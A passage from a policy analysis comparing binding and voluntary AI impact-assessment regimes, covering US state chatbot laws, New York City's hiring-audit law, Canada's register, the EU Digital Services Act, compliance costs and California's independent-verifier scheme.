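SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In this respect it is stronger than Colorado's law on automated decisions, which only the attorney general can enforce. The risk of a lawsuit may make operators more careful before release, but SB 243 doesn't require them to test anything.

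Colorado's chatbot law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties listed in the legislature's summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), do not include an assessment before release. The law bars operators from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed therapist's. Operators must also report each year on how they respond to users at risk of suicide, and the state must publish the reports, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026).

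The August draft of Colorado's rules comes closer to requiring tests. To decide whether an operator took reasonable measures against emotional dependence, the state would consider whether the operator regularly tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, and whether those safeguards still worked after the model changed. The scenarios include a chatbot that encourages a child to keep their conversations secret, or says it is lonely so that the child will stay. An operator could run such tests with simulated users in a day or two, much as ImpactBench does. The draft treats testing as evidence of reasonable care, not a condition of release, but a sensible operator would test first because it would otherwise have no test results to show if a child were harmed in the first week.

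Like other tests on simulated users, these wouldn't show whether real children see less of their friends. The annual reports could help fill this gap, because the law lets the attorney general ask for further measures of how well the safeguards work, as the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains. So far the reports concentrate on crises. The August draft would sensibly make operators report their total number of conversations along with their number of crisis referrals. A thousand referrals would be one in 1,000 conversations if the total were a million, but one in 100,000 if it were a hundred million. Even then, a higher rate could mean either that more users are in distress or that the chatbot is better at detecting it.

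Colorado's protection against emotional dependence covers only minors. Adults who use AI companions get a daily notice that the companion is AI, either repeated at least every three hours or shown continuously. The notice probably does little for heavily attached users, most of whom already know they are talking to software.

China's draft went furthest. A provider would have to carry out a security assessment when it launched a human-like service, when new technology substantially changed the service, and when the service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment would cover users' ages, how long they used the service, and how the provider identified and helped those at high risk, and the provider would send the report to the provincial regulator.

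Before launch, a provider can't know how long people will use its product, so the thresholds that trigger a later assessment are probably more useful here than the assessment at launch. They are also low enough to cover companion apps that are too small for the EU's Digital Services Act. But the Chinese government also uses security assessments to control political content, so a report that satisfies the regulator may focus more on what the chatbot refuses to discuss than on its users' loneliness.

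### Can Washington override the state laws?

Congress could override state AI laws by passing a federal one, and courts can strike down state laws that violate the Constitution, but a president can't repeal them by executive order. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) notes that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had supported a ten-year ban, even though it would have stopped his own state from regulating AI.

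In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that sought to replace state rules with a national approach and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act on the grounds that a duty to avoid unequal impacts might force AI models to give false results. That could happen if a developer altered accurate outputs to make groups look equal, but an impact assessment does not require this. An employer who finds a gap between groups can have a person review some applicants or decide not to use the software.

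Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law, while EPIC thought the repeal might leave xAI with little to challenge. As of 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected both Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, so federal pressure had not stopped either by then.

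The laws on children's use of chatbots face less of this pressure. In his order, Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, but told them not to propose overriding the states' child safety protections. That exception may not cover the chatbot laws' provisions for adults.

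## Do binding rules secure better assessments than voluntary standards?

An employer that is legally required to assess its CV software can still fail its applicants. It can ignore the requirement or do an assessment that overlooks how the software treats career breaks. It can also find a problem and leave the software unchanged, or make a change that doesn't help anyone get an interview. A comparison of binding and voluntary schemes therefore has to cover whether organisations do the assessments, whether the assessments are good, whether they lead to changes in the product, and whether people end up better off.

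Most research on binding duties covers only whether organisations do assessments and publish them. There is some evidence on the quality of assessments and a handful of cases in which a duty changed a product, but almost no evidence on whether people are better off. The fairest test would compare similar organisations with and without a duty, but such studies are hard to find. The existing evidence still modestly favours binding rules, provided it is clear who must do the assessment and someone outside the organisation can check the result.

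### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of software used in hiring and promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate. If the software shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

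US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require employers to address a gap.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early check on whether employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notices sent only to applicants.

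Outsiders can't work out a compliance rate from the 5% figure, because they don't know how many of the 267 employers used software that the law covers. The 14 audits would mean 16% compliance if 89 employers used such software, and 100% if only 14 did. The researchers call this "null compliance", since outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

Employers could avoid the duty mainly because of how the city defined the software. The law applies only if an employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a CV software's score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's own reading 40% needs an audit, but another using the same software with the weights reversed doesn't, as long as the score never overrules the recruiter. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and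 a rejected applicant can't see the weights or sue over a missing audit.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some were probably right. One of the other three said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York. The law changed how that company hired there, but the software stayed the same for everyone else.

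The published audits also seem too favorable. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups. Employers have a reason to withhold such results, because a posted audit can help someone sue for discrimination. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

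Even an audit done honestly can miss a serious problem. In the pilot described earlier, the CV software picked 12 of 80 people with career breaks and 96 of the other 320. Suppose the applicants were half men and half women, and 60 of the 80 with career breaks were women. At those rates, the software would pick about 51 of the 200 women and 57 of the 200 men, so the women's ratio would be 0.89 and the audit would look fine. The ratio for people with career breaks is 0.5, but the law doesn't require audits to include it, or ratios for age or disability. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

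### Who checked New York's employers?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The comparison doesn't cover companies that published no audit.

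The department relied mostly on complaints, but three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city helpline never reached it. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same main figures. *Null Compliance* says the department could not investigate without a complaint, while the comptroller found that it could but rarely did.

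The department's commissioner had already told the city council six months earlier that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not had many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Few complaints are weak evidence of compliance when most calls go to the wrong place and applicants rarely know what software rejected them.

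After the review, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better complaint handling and more technical help but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Its position may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff, a new research division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. Better enforcement could catch missing notices and poor audits, but it would do much less about an employer that can lawfully put itself outside the definition.

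The city has been even slower to find out whether applicants and employees are better off. In 2026, the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* ordered a study of how algorithmic tools and hiring software affect employees. The city also sets weaker requirements for itself. According to City & State (2026), a review by the state comptroller found that the city assessed the risks of its own AI voluntarily and relied on agencies to say which tools they used.

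### Missing assessments in Canada

Canada's directive requires federal departments to publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least count them. In April 2024, CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that Joanna Redden of Western University had spent two years collecting examples of automated tools from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. She found 303 tools, 95% of them in federal agencies, but the public register of assessments had 18 entries.

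The government replied that the directive covers only systems with a direct impact on people or businesses, and that many of the tools had none. One searches a social network for sightings of invasive plants. Other tools were pilots that may have ended. These points reasonably explain part of the gap. But if even one in five of the roughly 288 federal tools directly affected people, that would be about 58 tools, compared with only 18 assessments.

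Nobody could work out the real figure without a list of the systems in use, which the government published in November 2025. The register covers over 400 systems at 42 institutions, including some that departments are still only exploring (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggested linking each system to its assessment where one is available. This would cost little, and readers could start by asking about the systems without a link.

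Coverage is also uneven. According to World Privacy Forum, nearly half of the assessments published as of August 2024 concerned the immigration department. That department has reason to be careful because its systems can affect whether a family lives together, but the concentration suggests that other departments either have few such systems or are less diligent.

### Platforms' risk reports in the EU

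The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of scope because the European Commission names each service that has to assess its risks. Amazon and Zalando disputed their designations, but they had to do so openly in court, and both lost at first instance. The first group of platforms published their risk reports in November 2024, so this duty has produced assessments.

In March 2025 the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology and a coalition of other campaign groups reviewed the quality of those reports. They complained that the reports concentrated on harmful content posted by users and said much less about risks from the platforms' design, such as recommendation systems. They also found little data to show that safeguards worked, and little sign of real consultation. Campaigners are not neutral judges, and they saw only the public versions, from which companies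 can remove confidential material. But even a sympathetic reader has no reason to believe a safeguard works if the report offers no data on it.

The compulsory audits may not improve the platforms' assessments much. As with ISO certificates, an auditor can more easily confirm that a procedure exists than judge whether the platform's conclusions are right.

The act has changed at least one product. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain, TikTok Lite, that rewarded users for watching videos and inviting friends with points they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission opened an investigation because TikTok had not assessed the risks, including addiction, before the launch. It threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok withdrew them within days. That August the company made a legally binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

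The Commission could act quickly because it only had to show that an assessment was missing. Proving that the rewards harmed people would have taken much longer, as the chatbot trials suggest. For the same reason, we can't tell from the case whether anyone's well-being improved after TikTok withdrew the rewards. ChatGPT's search function now comes under the same duty, so OpenAI faces a similar risk if it launches a feature that could seriously affect users without assessing it first.

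### How companies reshape a duty

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, law professor Andrew Selbst (2021) anticipated much of what happened in New York. He distinguishes two aims of requiring assessments. One is to make a company think about harms early enough to reduce them. The other is to create a record of what it decided and why, so that outsiders can hold it accountable and legislators can learn from the record.

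IFOW's *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a think tank's summary of his article, explains that an assessment depends on expertise and information that only the system's creators have. A regulator therefore needs companies' cooperation and has to give them some discretion. But companies will tend to use that discretion to make money and avoid lawsuits.

Selbst draws on research into how American employers responded to civil rights law. Many wrote anti-discrimination policies and opened complaints offices, and judges gradually came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment. Something similar could happen with the CV software, even if nobody lies. Legislators would ask whether it is fair to applicants, and the employer's lawyers would reduce this to whether an auditor's report shows ratios above 0.8. Consultants would start selling such reports, and after a few years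 the regulator would ask for nothing else.

New York's experience supports the argument, though employers there mostly used their discretion to decide whether the law applied to them. California's risk assessment requirement gives businesses similar discretion, because they can avoid an assessment by deciding that their recruiters have real control over the outcome.

Selbst still sees value in assessment duties, though he expects them at first to do little to make companies reduce harm early. A record can be valuable even when compliance is incomplete, and he thinks a duty can slowly change a profession as companies hire people to do the work and those people come to care about it. To help this along, he wants regulators to learn how developers work and find the "pause points" at which a team already stops and could export information. For a chatbot, one such point might be the meeting at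 which the developer picks a version to release.

There is some evidence that public records are useful. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published an account of an immigration and refugee lawyer in Canada who reads the published assessments to understand the systems that affect his clients' cases, which he couldn't do with a private company's internal review. In New York, the comptroller needed the posted audits to show how much the city had missed.

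However, this reply to Selbst's worry works only for records that outsiders can get. Under Colorado's repealed act, deployers would have kept their assessments private unless the attorney general asked for them. A lawyer preparing for a hearing next week can't use a private assessment, though it may still help a court years later.

### When does a duty change decisions?

Older kinds of assessment give a better idea of what makes a legal duty to assess effective. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two US departments that had the same legal duty to assess privacy and were planning to put radio chips in travel documents. The State Department published a very brief assessment of its new passports and dealt with the main risks only after strong public criticism. The Department of Homeland Security examined its plan much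 more thoroughly and later dropped the chips, which had also performed badly in tests. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had an assertive head and expert staff close to the people running the projects.

This compares two cases, so other differences between the departments could explain the result. But the result fits Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of how the US Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers responded to environmental impact statements. Taylor found that the statements mattered most when an agency had its own environmental specialists and those specialists could point to outside critics who might sue. Each group had less influence alone, because the critics lacked inside knowledge and managers could overrule the specialists.

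The threat of a lawsuit mattered even though the law behind these statements forbids very little. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency can build a dam after describing the damage it will do, but if it leaves the damage out, a court may send the whole project back.

In 2020 Britain's Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's data protection impact assessment had not properly dealt with the risks to people's rights, and the force had never checked adequately whether the software had a racial or sex bias. Independent scientists then tested the software and found that differences in error rates between groups depended on how close a match the police required. The police resumed using it at a setting where the scientists had found no statistically significant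 difference. The binding duty led to a better assessment and a change in the system, though people who object to being scanned at all will not think they are better off.

Binding rules sometimes improve only the assessment, not the AI system itself. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI in 2023. That October, the UK's data protection regulator issued a preliminary notice because it thought Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks, especially for teenagers. Snap revised its assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 because it was satisfied with the new version and the safeguards. The chatbot remained available throughout. The regulator clearly got a better assessment than Snap had produced unprompted, but it is far less clear how much the chatbot changed.

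All these duties had more influence when someone outside the project team could delay the project or send it back. Applicants in New York had no such power, and the city hardly used its own power for two years.

### What do assessments cost?

The best-known official estimate of compliance costs comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. For a high-risk system worth about €170,000, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the developer €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, which together is 5% to 9% of the system's value. Staff time for human oversight would cost the organisation using the system €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

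A company that has no quality management system would pay much more. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. For a developer that sells 50 such systems a year for a total of €8.5 million, the set-up cost is 2% to 4% of one year's sales. A start-up that sells only one system would spend more on set-up than it earned from the sale. Critics therefore have a strong argument that fixed costs burden small firms, even if the average cost looks affordable.

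These were forecasts, made before any company had complied. They also leave out the fundamental rights impact assessment, which legislators added later. Estimates can change greatly with the details of a rule. California's privacy agency first estimated that its regulations, which also require cybersecurity audits, would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. After narrowing the regulations, it cut the estimate to about $1.2 billion.

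Binding rules can also cause long delays. The White House found in 2020 that a US environmental impact statement took four and a half years on average. That figure covers major projects such as highways, and the same delay would make no sense for a chatbot that its developer replaces every few months. But it shows how slow assessments can become when agencies respond to each lawsuit by writing longer documents.

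Whether an assessment is worth its cost depends on how much harm it prevents. If the employer with 4,000 applicants pays £20,000 for an assessment that stops 80 people from wrongly losing an interview, it pays £250 per interview in the first year, which seems well worth it. At a company with 100 applicants, the same software would wrongly deny about two people an interview, so the assessment would cost £10,000 for each. It would be better for the developer to do the expensive tests once, and for the small company to do a short check of its own jobs and applicants.

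The number of people affected is a better basis for an exemption than the number of employees. Colorado's repealed act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees, but a firm with 20 employees can use software to score a million loan applications.

### Can law freeze a poor method?

Opponents of binding rules also fear that a law will lock in today's methods while better ones appear. New York's audit, for example, is built around the same kind of comparison as the 0.8 convention for impact ratios, which dates from federal guidelines of 1978. Even if a researcher devised a better test for bias against disabled applicants, the city would still require employers to report only figures on sex and race or ethnicity.

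Binding rules become outdated when legislators write the assessment method into them, which they can avoid doing. Canada's directive is binding, but the government has repeatedly changed its questionnaire and scoring without passing a new law. Voluntary standards can also become outdated. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, and IEEE has not replaced its 2020 well-being standard. A single company can update or weaken its own procedure in a week.

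A sensible law would specify who must assess a system, which results they must publish and who can check them, and leave the tests to guidance that a regulator can update. Supporters of flexible rules tend to overlook that a more open method gives companies more discretion, and Selbst's argument is about how companies use that discretion. The regulator would need enough expertise to reject a bad test, and New York's department told the council that it lacked this expertise.

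### Schemes that mix the two

Several schemes combine a voluntary standard with some legal or commercial reason to follow it.

A developer that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law, which saves both developers and regulators money when the standard is good. A weak standard shifts the work to the regulator. If a standard tested for bias by sex and ethnicity alone, CV software with other biases could pass, and the regulator would have to show that it still broke the law. Relying on standards can also delay the law, as it did when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems.

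Other laws offer companies a defence. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company can escape liability if it discovered a violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised framework such as NIST's. Colorado's 2024 act contained a similar defence. Such defences address the fear that testing creates evidence against the company. They work best when the company has to fix what it finds. If it only needed to have a framework on file, the defence would reward the symbolic compliance that Selbst describes.

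Buyers can impose conditions without waiting for a regulator. An employer could refuse to license the CV software unless the supplier provides results for people with career breaks, and reserve the right to end the contract if the gap grows by more than 5 percentage points. Large public buyers have more leverage, so South Korea's preference for assessed products could matter. But a buyer protects applicants only if it cares about them, and one that mainly wants to process CVs faster may never read the results.

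California has chosen independent verifiers under SB 813. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also consult AI companies, safety experts and others, and write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest.

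The law explicitly makes using a verifier optional for companies, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version would have given certified developers a much stronger defence. The final wording is better for people who suffer harm, but it gives companies less reason to pay for an audit. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

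A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a verifier that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers randomly selected some of 473 factories for a different system, in which they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

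This is some of the strongest evidence on any kind of outside checking, because random assignment rules out most other explanations and the researchers measured the pollution itself. Smoke is easier to measure than fairness or loneliness, so the effect on AI audits might be smaller. California could still borrow the design by having its agency assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund.

### The three approaches compared

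In the table, "evidence" means studies or documented cases support the entry, though some entries rest on a single case. "Argument" means the entry follows from how the scheme works and still needs testing.

| | Voluntary | Binding | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Evidence: patchy. Developers' release reports leave out most social impacts. | Evidence: high when a regulator names who must assess, as with EU platforms. Unknown when companies decide for themselves, as in New York. | Argument: reaches companies that want a sale or a legal defence, and few others. |
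| Depth | Evidence: ranges from large trials on human users to a single vague sentence. | Evidence: often narrow. New York's audits cover only sex and race or ethnicity. | Argument: about as deep as the standard or contract behind it. |
| Disclosure | Evidence: uneven, and several developers now publish less than they did. | Evidence: better when publication is compulsory, but New York employers withheld some audits and Canada's register had 18 assessments in 2024. | Argument: buyers and regulators may see results that the public doesn't. |
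| Outside checking | Argument: a certificate gives outsiders more assurance about procedures than about products. | Evidence: varies widely. New York's department found one problem where the comptroller found at least 17. | Evidence: pollution auditors in Gujarat were more honest when the factories didn't choose or pay them. |
| Consequences | Argument: lost customers or reputation, mostly for companies that sell to businesses. | Evidence: strong in a few cases, such as TikTok Lite and South Wales Police, and weak in New York. | Argument: a lost contract, or a weaker position in court. |
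| Speed of revision | Evidence: fast for a company's own procedure, slow for international standards. | Evidence: Canada has revised its questionnaire repeatedly, while New York's basic test has stayed the same. | Evidence: slow in the EU, where standards bodies had published one harmonised standard under the AI Act by October 2026. |
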